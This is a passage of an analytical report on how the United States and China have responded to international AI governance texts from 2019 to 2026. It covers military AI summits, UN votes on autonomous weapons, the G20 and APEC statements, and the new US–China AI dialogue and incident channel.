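Governments restored the nuclear passage at the second REAIM summit, on 9 and 10 September 2024. The supporters said it was "especially crucial" that people stay in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made nearly the same promise in 2022, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025).

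More than 90 states took part and 61 supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). China was one of about 30 participants that did not support it, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). China had sent a delegation and could have supported the text, so this was a clear refusal.

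China gave no reason. The day after the summit, a Chinese television reporter asked spokesperson Mao Ning about it. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao did not mention the Blueprint but said that the delegation had presented China's principles, such as a "prudent and responsible attitude" and support for multilateralism, and that other parties had received them well.

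Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offered several possible explanations in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. China might have feared that accepting the nuclear principle would lead to pressure to reveal more about its weapons and command systems. It might also have been protesting American chip restrictions, avoiding a mostly Western event hosted by a US ally, or siding with Russia, which opposed the nuclear principle. Zhao added that the Blueprint contains many other general commitments China was not ready to make, and concluded that it was "hard to tell" whether the nuclear principle was the main reason.

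China's endorsement of the Call to Action in The Hague weakens two of these explanations, South Korea's role as host and the chip dispute. South Korea had also co-hosted that first summit, and the United States had imposed its first sweeping restrictions on advanced chips in October 2022, four months before China's endorsement. Both factors may still have mattered more by the Seoul summit in 2024.

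The Blueprint's nuclear passage was new and broadly worded. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which suggests that Beijing did not object to the principle in Seoul. But the Blueprint, unlike the Lima statement, also covers actions that inform the decision. China later abstained on a similarly broad UN resolution about nuclear command systems, which also suggests that its objection was to the scope. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* connected the refusal in Seoul with an earlier White House disclosure that China had been unwilling to commit to limits. RSIS (2025) saw a "growing consensus" in the Blueprint's nuclear passage and the statement by the Chinese and American leaders, which is true of the principle but overlooks the difference in scope.

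Two other passages may have put China off. The supporters acknowledged the US Political Declaration, which China had declined to join, as one of several initiatives on military AI. They also called for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors". They added that such measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI, but Washington justifies its chip restrictions in similar terms, and Chinese officials may have noticed the similarity. No Chinese official is known to have raised either point.

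Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, offered a simpler explanation. He told Fox News (2024) that Beijing probably refused because of its "general opposition to signing multilateral agreements". That is hard to believe, since Beijing had endorsed both the Call to Action and the Bletchley Declaration the year before.

The US endorsement of the Blueprint is easier to explain. South Korean officials told Reuters that the text had much in common with the US declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*. On nuclear weapons, the Biden administration was repeating a promise it had already made.

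### Why neither government endorsed the third text

At the Paris summit in February 2025, France launched a declaration on keeping human control of AI-enabled weapons, separate from the summit's main statement. Neither the United States nor China is known to have endorsed it or explained why not. The American absence is unsurprising, since Vance also refused the main statement. China endorsed the main statement, which covered only civilian AI, so it was evidently willing to please the French hosts that week. If France offered it the weapons declaration too, the subject was probably the obstacle.

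The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Waldersee reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the Pathways to Action on the final day and that the United States and China "opted out". After others joined later, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan, but not the United States or China.

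According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), this was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported. Waldersee reports no official reason from either government. Several people at the summit said that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the fear that Washington might annex Greenland, as well as disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. These tensions could explain why Washington did not want to support a European initiative, but they don't explain China's refusal.

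Another possible reason is that the third text was more concrete. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more detailed policies, even non-binding ones. Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries won't accept them. This explanation fits China fairly well, since it had already declined the less detailed Blueprint, but the United States less well, because its 2023 declaration had also asked for legal reviews, testing and training.

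The arrival of the Trump administration was probably the more important change in Washington. In the Pathways to Action, supporters took note of two General Assembly resolutions on military AI. The United States had opposed the second only three months earlier, as Klare reported, and had objected to any UN control over AI. The administration may therefore have disliked the link to the UN more than the advice on testing. About two weeks later, it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention the UN's work on AI governance and contains no comparable advice.

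The Pathways to Action does not mention nuclear weapons, although an expert commission created at the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on human control over their use. RSIS argues that the omission "should not come as a surprise" because nuclear powers don't want conditions on how they use their arsenals. This explanation is only partly convincing, since the United States had endorsed a nuclear passage in Seoul. The drafters may have left the subject out to win back China's support, but China did not endorse the document.

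It is also the only one of the three REAIM texts to name "loss of control" as a risk. Its supporters warned that AI's capabilities might advance faster than armed forces' methods of checking them, and mentioned artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. There is no evidence that these references bothered either government. They appear briefly in a long document that both had more obvious reasons to avoid.

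### How they voted on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without human input. The resolutions mostly concern how governments should discuss these weapons. None of the three adopted from 2023 to 2025 bans them.

| Adopted | In favour | Against | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
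| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Yes | Abstained |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Yes | Abstained |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | No | Abstained |

The Assembly asked the UN secretary-general for a report on the subject in the first resolution and approved informal consultations in New York in the second. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains that the second resolution contains no mandate to negotiate a treaty because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed one. The Biden administration did not want a treaty either, so its yes votes were votes for more discussion.

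The third resolution went further. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), its supporters called on the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva to finish the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. The United States voted no. Both the text and the president had changed since the previous vote, so it is difficult to say which change mattered more, but the Trump administration voted against several UN texts on AI that autumn.

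China's three abstentions are puzzling because it had argued in 2023 for working through the UN. China may prefer the Geneva group, where any government can block a decision, to the General Assembly, where a majority can outvote it. Abstaining also let China avoid siding with either Russia, which opposed the resolutions, or the many developing countries that supported them.

An abstention is not good evidence that a government wants to build killer robots. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the governments that abstained in 2024. These countries fear Russia and may not want to rule out weapons that could help them defend themselves.

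The UN library's entry for the General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) names China and Russia as additional sponsors. This is almost certainly a cataloguing mistake, since Russia had voted against both earlier resolutions and China had abstained on them.

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported another large majority in a 2026 vote, but the total does not show how the United States or China voted.

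### Which weapons China would ban

China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons since 2018, which sounds more restrictive than the American position. But it would ban only a very narrow group of them. In a paper for the Geneva expert group in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and gave the unacceptable kind five features:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
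- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop abilities beyond what people expected.

Under China's definition, a weapon apparently has to have all five features to be unacceptable. Most campaigners would want strict limits on a drone that circles over a battlefield for two hours, identifies a tank on its own and destroys it without human approval, and would call it an autonomous weapon. But the drone falls outside China's definition if its software cannot learn during the flight, or if its operator could have called it back, so a manufacturer could exclude almost any such weapon by adding an off switch.

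Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, since it could attack the troops who launched it. China could therefore accept a treaty on these terms without giving up anything it is likely to build. When China first called for a ban in 2018, it specified that the ban would apply only to using such weapons, which left governments free to develop them.

China may have proposed this definition in good faith. It fairly describes what people fear most about military AI, a weapon that learns unpredictably and that nobody can stop, and a ban would at least put that limit into law. China also expects acceptable weapons to remain under human control and comply with the laws of war. But nearly all the autonomous weapons that armed forces want would count as acceptable, and for those China proposes general principles and few specific limits.

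### What governments decided in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The United States and China both belong to it. In 2023 its members told the expert group to draft, by consensus, the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments still have to decide which of these weapons to prohibit.

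The convention's members met again in November for a week-long review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The United States, like Russia, wanted more freedom to develop such weapons, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

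On 21 November the members compromised. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported. The seven countries that had proposed negotiations did not get them, and the United States avoided committing to a treaty.

Deen's headline calls the result a dead end, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but accepted that it could also be seen negatively. "Dead end" is too strong, because the experts now have a deadline and a clearer task. But they must work by consensus, so any member can block them in 2028.

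The same rule means that both governments endorsed the decision, if only by not blocking it. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language but are not reported to have blamed China. China may not have needed to object because others already were. It also has less reason than the United States to oppose the word "binding", provided the experts adopt something close to its own definition. If they propose limits on weapons that an operator can still switch off, China will have to decide whether to block those limits itself.

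## Which AI texts have both governments accepted at the United Nations, APEC and the G20?

The United States and China have both accepted general texts on AI at the United Nations, in the G20 and in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. They did so under Biden and both Trump administrations. These texts promote growth, skills and wider access to AI, and none contains a warning of catastrophe. In February 2026, however, the United States voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, while China voted in favour.

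| Text | How it passed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, June 2019 | Consensus | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Consensus | Endorsed; led the drafting | Endorsed; co-sponsored |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Consensus | Endorsed; co-sponsored | Endorsed; led the drafting |
| UN resolution 79/325, on the panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Consensus | Endorsed by not objecting | Endorsed |
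| APEC AI Initiative, November 2025 | Consensus | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| G20 Johannesburg declaration, November 2025 | Adopted without the United States | Declined | Endorsed |
| Appointment of the UN panel, February 2026 | Recorded vote | Declined; voted no | Endorsed; voted yes |
| APEC Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | Consensus | Endorsed | Endorsed |

### How each government came to support the other's UN resolution

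On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. The United States led the drafting, and China was one of 123 co-sponsors. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. No member asked for a vote on either text.

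The American resolution is mainly about how AI systems should behave. It encourages governments to promote testing before and after a system's release, protect personal data and help people tell AI-generated content from real content. It also calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law.

The Chinese resolution is about access to AI. Capacity building means helping poorer countries acquire the computing power, data and trained people they need to use AI and develop their own. The resolution's supporters wanted richer countries to help with training, infrastructure and shared knowledge. They also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".

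The two governments could support each other's texts because each had addressed the other's main interest in its own. The Americans had given a lot of space to digital divides and development, which they needed to do anyway to win over developing countries. The Chinese text repeats the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". After the July vote, the US mission to the UN said that it had worked to strengthen the Chinese draft on this point and on human rights. The US therefore co-sponsored the Chinese text partly because its wording had been changed.

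China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the resolutions complementary and thanked the Americans for their positive role. He also criticised a US plan to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, which he thought hard to reconcile with the resolution the United States had just co-sponsored. Beijing could evidently read "non-discriminatory" as a criticism of American restrictions, and Washington could read it as ordinary language about open markets. The White House later cited the mutual co-sponsorship in its readout of the Lima meeting, just before the sentence on nuclear weapons.

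Both resolutions apply only to AI "in the non-military domain", which kept arguments about weapons out of the negotiations. The American text lists dangers including discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents and malicious actors, but it does not mention loss of human control or AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction.

The March resolution's audience explains this omission better than a drop in US and Chinese concern does, since both governments had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley less than five months earlier. A resolution passes without a vote only if none of the 193 member governments objects, and many of them had more reason to worry about being left without AI than about losing control of it.

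### The UN panel that the United States first accepted and then opposed

The Biden administration and China both joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which led to the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI. The General Assembly settled the details of the panel and dialogue in resolution 79/325, which it adopted, again without a vote, on 26 August 2025, seven months into Trump's second term.

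The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two nationals of any country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Like the 2024 resolutions, the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI, and neither can make rules.

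The Trump administration could have called a vote on the resolution in August 2025 but did not, which is the weakest form of endorsement. Its real view became clear four weeks later, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration may have settled its position only after the resolution passed, or it may have seen no point in forcing a vote it was bound to lose.

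The United States voted against the panel's proposed members in February 2026, when the General Assembly had to approve them. Secretary-General António Guterres had chosen 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the other no vote, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and most of America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence.

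That objection is hard to sustain if taken literally, because a panel that summarises research and cannot recommend policies does not control anything. But governments worry about precedent, and American officials may have expected the panel's findings to become the basis for later UN rules. They probably did not object to its balance of nationalities, because Guterres had chosen two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese experts, Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

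The vote also marks a large change in the American attitude to the UN. After the March 2024 resolution, Biden's ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, praised the Assembly for choosing "to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". Less than two years later, her successors objected to the UN studying AI under its own name.

China has consistently said that the UN should be the main forum for AI governance, and the panel and dialogue suit it well. At the UN, no host can exclude China from the second day of a meeting, as Britain apparently did at Bletchley. China can also count on sympathy from many developing countries, which make up most of the UN's members. Supporting the panel requires little of China, because the panel has no power to inspect Chinese models or demand information about them. China is more selective in supporting the UN on weapons, and has abstained in votes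 on autonomous weapons.

### The G20 principles and an American boycott

The oldest AI text that both governments accepted is a set of G20 principles drawn from the OECD's AI principles. G20 ministers adopted them in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019, during Trump's first term, and G20 leaders then welcomed them in Osaka.

Under the five principles for trustworthy AI, systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human values and fairness, and be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge their results. They should also be robust, secure and safe, and the organisations behind them should be accountable. The safety principle covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, but it predates modern chatbots and does not mention systems that resist human control. A second group of recommendations is for governments to invest in research, prepare workers for change and cooperate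 internationally.

The ministers described the principles as non-binding. G20 leaders reaffirmed them in New Delhi in 2023, with Biden present, so a commitment the United States made under the first Trump administration continued under a Democratic one without apparent difficulty.

The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. Trump said South Africa was persecuting its white Afrikaner minority, which the South African government denies. The other leaders adopted a declaration anyway, including passages on AI and on helping African countries benefit from it. China's premier, Li Qiang, attended.

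Washington had objected to the G20 issuing any leaders' declaration without American agreement, so it declined the whole text. Its absence is therefore not evidence of what it thought of the AI passages. Three weeks earlier, it had accepted similar ideas at APEC.

### What APEC leaders accepted in Gyeongju

APEC leaders adopt texts by consensus. At their meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 31 October and 1 November 2025, they adopted the *APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030)*. In its opening lines, they recognised AI's potential to "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide" through innovation, higher productivity and growth (APEC, 2025).

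In the accompanying Gyeongju Declaration, APEC leaders called for members to cooperate in building "AI capacities at all levels", attract investment in AI infrastructure and keep innovation human-centred, accessible and trustworthy, according to Manila Bulletin's *APEC leaders launch AI for All vision* (2025). South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, presented the plan as a way for people everywhere to share AI's benefits.

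Trump left South Korea before the summit began, but the United States still endorsed and influenced its results. Gulf Daily News reported that analysts saw Washington's views in the declaration because, unlike the year before, the leaders mentioned neither multilateralism nor the World Trade Organization (WTO). Heo Yoon, a trade professor at Sogang University in Seoul, thought the other members had at least partly accepted that free trade based on multilateralism and the WTO would be difficult to restore.

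### How ministers prepared the ground in Chengdu

China hosted APEC in 2026, and its officials put AI on the agenda months before the leaders met. On 23 July, ministers responsible for digital policy met in Chengdu and issued the *2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Statement* (2026), in which they acknowledged APEC members' "different approaches to their respective digital and AI policies". The United States could therefore continue to oppose strict regulation, and China could continue to license chatbots, without contradicting the statement.

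The ministers encouraged members to build networks, train people in using AI and help small businesses adopt it. They wanted members to share AI knowledge and technology voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms". They also supported open-source projects with strong security, which probably pleased Beijing, and asked members to respect intellectual property, a long-standing American demand.

The ministers acknowledged the risks of data breaches, online scams and "the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies". They expressed "deep concern" only about the scams, which they said threatened people's savings and trust in digital systems. They gave no examples of misuse, though they could have meant hacking or biological weapons. They did not mention AI systems escaping human control.

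A day later, an APEC forum on AI issued a second text in the name of the member economies, the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (APEC, 2026). The economies encouraged AI development that "prioritizes security" and promised to promote innovation that addresses risks. They also praised "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" and called cross-border data flows critical to AI development. The only new activity they committed to was a series of policy discussions on AI within an existing APEC committee.

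Chinese state television reported the result with pride. In CCTV News's *Focus on innovation, governance and inclusion* (2026, in Chinese), APEC's executive director, Eduardo Pedrosa, said that APEC had no intention of imposing one standardised system on its members and that he wanted their different systems to work together. Experts at the forum added that APEC values consensus, voluntary action and gradual progress, and does not require members to adopt the same policies. This approach has advantages for a forum that includes both the United States and China, but it also explains why APEC's texts require so little of members.

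### What the Shenzhen Outlook of November 2026 says about AI

The dispute over chips intensified again before the leaders arrived in Shenzhen. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from accessing advanced American chips through data centres abroad. The next day Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, announced that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that they had discussed the safe deployment of AI and, for the first time, the role of data in its growth.

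The leaders adopted their main text on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), and all 21 economies took part. Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders the same day that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, though the text did not require the United States to accept any.

In the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (APEC, 2026), the leaders promised to support "human-centric innovation, responsible approaches" and the use of digital and emerging technologies across the economy. They commended the AI Initiative from Gyeongju and encouraged members to deal with online scams, data leaks and the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies".

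The last phrase is almost the same as the one ministers had accepted in July, but without the word "AI". The Chinese version, which Chuanguan News's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026, in Chinese) reproduces from Xinhua, still refers to the deliberate misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". A translator may have worked from an earlier draft, in which case somebody changed the English wording late in the negotiations.

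If so, nobody is known to have explained the change. The Trump administration, which now prefers to call AI "super intelligence", may not have wanted the older name in a new text, or some members may not have wanted to single AI out as dangerous. The change makes little practical difference, because "digital and emerging technologies" plainly includes AI, but it means the English text never names AI as a source of risk.

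The leaders also adopted a separate statement on technology and jobs (APEC, 2026), in which they promised to protect workers' rights and expand retraining for people whose work is changing. They wanted employment services to use new technology to match people with jobs. The arrangements for follow-up are unusually specific for APEC. A working group on human resources will carry out the statement and report on its progress each year, according to the Chinese text published by Xinhua (2026).

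### Why APEC called its declaration an "Outlook"

China had planned a "Shenzhen Declaration". Before the summit, a Chinese official quoted by Shenzhen Government Online said it would be the meeting's most important outcome. The leaders' text was instead titled "Outlook", and officials did not explain the change. Lianhe Zaobao's *APEC joint declaration becomes an "Outlook"* (2026, in Chinese) notes that Xinhua had first reported the adoption of a leaders' declaration, and that APEC's website listed the Outlook among past declarations but soon removed it. The website later had a page titled *2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration*, so the two names probably refer to the same text.

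Some members may have found "declaration" too strong a word for a document with so little content, or may have agreed to the text only under a more modest name. The leaders described APEC's principles as "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building".

Lianhe Zaobao also notes that the leaders did not mention the WTO, the multilateral trading system or rare earths, the metals whose export China restricts. Each would have been awkward for either Washington or Beijing. In *Shenzhen APEC*, Singh (2026) credited China with getting all 21 members to adopt a common text, but called the summit a success for the hosts rather than a breakthrough.

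### Why these texts survive a change of president

The G20 principles and the APEC texts have won more support from the two governments than the Paris declaration or the UN panel, partly because they set out goals that most governments already have. Biden and Trump disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI, but a text about productivity and skills is compatible with either policy because both presidents wanted American companies to build AI, American workers to learn to use it and other countries to buy it.

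The texts also create almost nothing for a new administration to withdraw from. APEC's follow-up work takes place in existing committees, and governments decide for themselves what to share. The UN panel, by contrast, is a new institution with its own members and reports. The United States did not block the proposal in August 2025, but six months later it refused to help set the panel up.

Because leaders' declarations require consensus, a new administration can have a phrase it dislikes removed at the next meeting. The others usually give way because they would otherwise have no text at all. APEC dropped the WTO from its declarations in this way. The United States has therefore continued to support APEC's AI texts partly because they have changed to suit it, so its support does not show that the Trump administration holds the same views as its predecessor.

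The same process makes these texts poor evidence of what either government fears. A member that thinks a warning about losing control of AI is exaggerated can keep it out, even if the other twenty want it in. APEC's texts do not mention catastrophic risk, which shows at most that no such warning had unanimous support. Nobody may have proposed one, since APEC is a forum for trade and growth.

### China's plan for its own AI organisation

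China has also made its own proposals, starting with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023. In it, Beijing called for testing by risk level and for human control, requests that Wu repeated at Bletchley. Beijing also complained about American policy, opposing technological monopolies, the use of AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs, and "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. It supported discussions on a UN body to govern AI.

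China followed it with a more detailed Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan has 13 points, including shared infrastructure, open-source development, common standards and lower energy use. It also calls on governments to assess AI's risks promptly and share information about threats, and supports the UN panel and dialogue.

At the same conference, Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. In remarks at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said the organisation would provide the world with "public goods on AI". He also offered to help APEC members improve their AI skills and narrow the digital divide.

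China has backed this message with practical offers. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, it promised people from developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to CCTV News. It also planned to deploy Mazu, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, in 30 countries. A government that lacks engineers or reliable forecasts has good reason to welcome such help, whatever it thinks of China's views on sovereignty or export controls.

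The United States is not known to have endorsed any of these proposals. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, three days before China's plan, included a plan to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that deal with AI. American officials also criticised international efforts that they thought would lead to burdensome regulation. In a speech to the Security Council that September, Kratsios ruled out centralised control by any international body, presumably including one based in Shanghai.

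The Trump administration opposed the UN panel too, so the American position does not depend entirely on who proposes an institution. But any American president would have a further objection to a Chinese-led organisation, because joining it would help a rival set the agenda. Biden's officials co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN, where the United States could negotiate the wording and China gained no permanent role. They would have had much more trouble accepting an organisation based in China.

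China did not get the proposed organisation into APEC's main texts even in the year it hosted. The two Chengdu statements and the Shenzhen Outlook do not mention it. Chinese officials may have left it out to avoid an argument, or other members may have refused to include it. Either way, Beijing settled for a text that the United States would accept.

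## What have Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to start a government dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both governments announced these agreements in September 2026 in almost identical words. Neither has publicly said which incidents would justify a warning or what should happen after one. In November a financial news site reported that the leaders had also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but no official on either side is known to have confirmed it.

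| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Trump's visit to Beijing | Agreement to hold a dialogue, which only China formally announced |
| 19–20 September | Trade talks in the United States | First AI dialogue under Trump |
| 23–25 September | Xi's state visit to Washington | Matching statements on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November | Leaders' meeting in Shenzhen | Discussion of AI; no published agreement known |

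### How the dialogue began

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to hold talks on it between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The Americans were vaguer about an AI dialogue. The White House had published its results two days earlier in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted after Guo's briefing that Washington had still not formally announced a dialogue. Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confirmed it only in passing. When Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails so that AI "does not go crazy", Trump replied, "We talked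 about it." DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation.

The plan became firmer in July, when sources told Reuters they expected talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks would cover the risks of increasingly powerful models and the tensions caused by the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

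Officials held those talks on the weekend before the state visit, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges in the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard diplomatic wording. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Some headlines shortened this to "first AI dialogue", but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

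The trade setting has advantages, since Bessent already had regular contact with Chinese officials and both sides wanted results to announce during the visit. But it could also make the AI talks fragile. The tariff truce needs frequent renewal, and if it collapsed, officials might cancel the AI sessions along with the trade talks. Neither government has said whether later sessions will remain part of the trade consultations.

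### What the leaders told each other in Washington

Shortly before the visit, both governments dismissed warnings about AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called fears about AI's threat to humanity a "sick conspiracy" intended to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic head Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" intended to help the United States. Amodei had called for stricter rules on the most advanced models and argued that these rules would require US-Chinese cooperation.

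Xi was more accommodating when he met Trump at the White House on 24 September. He said the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and could continue their dialogue and work together to prevent misuse of AI. He also called for people to keep control of the technology. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026).

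Sputnik's account of Trump's reply needs some caution because it probably came from the Chinese readout, and officials tend to choose the agreeable parts when summarising the other side's remarks. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes the contrast between his public position and the talks his officials were holding.

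### Comparing the two September texts

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the visit, late on Friday 25 September. A few hours later, the Chinese government released a list of eight results, which appeared in English in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI was seventh on the list, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American clauses, so readers can compare the two versions line by line.

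| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
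| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

The two governments' clauses on the dialogue's purpose and channel match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Officials probably negotiated the sentences together, and each government then used its own term for the technology.

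Other parts of the two texts differ much more. The Americans announced that China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of US coal in both 2027 and 2028, and that the two sides were still working on shortages of rare earths, but the Chinese list includes neither point. On Iran, the White House wrote that the country could never have a nuclear weapon, and Beijing that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. Each government evidently felt free to omit or soften what it disliked, so the close match on AI is good evidence that both accepted the dialogue and the channel.

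The Americans described the dialogue as already "established", while the Chinese wrote "agree on the establishment", as if it still had to be set up. The difference is slight, because both referred to a "next" exchange and so apparently counted the September session as the first.

The two governments worded the date differently. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American "by November" but not the Chinese "in November". Beijing's English and Chinese versions also differ. Chinese officials promised the next "exchange" in November in the English version, but the next "dialogue" in the Chinese original, also published by Xinhua (2026). A conversation between the two presidents could count as an exchange, but the Chinese wording suggests a proper session of the new body.

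The largest difference is Trump's use of "super intelligence", which he prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Unlike researchers, Trump uses the term for AI in general, so an "SI incident" and an "AI incident" should mean the same thing. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term.

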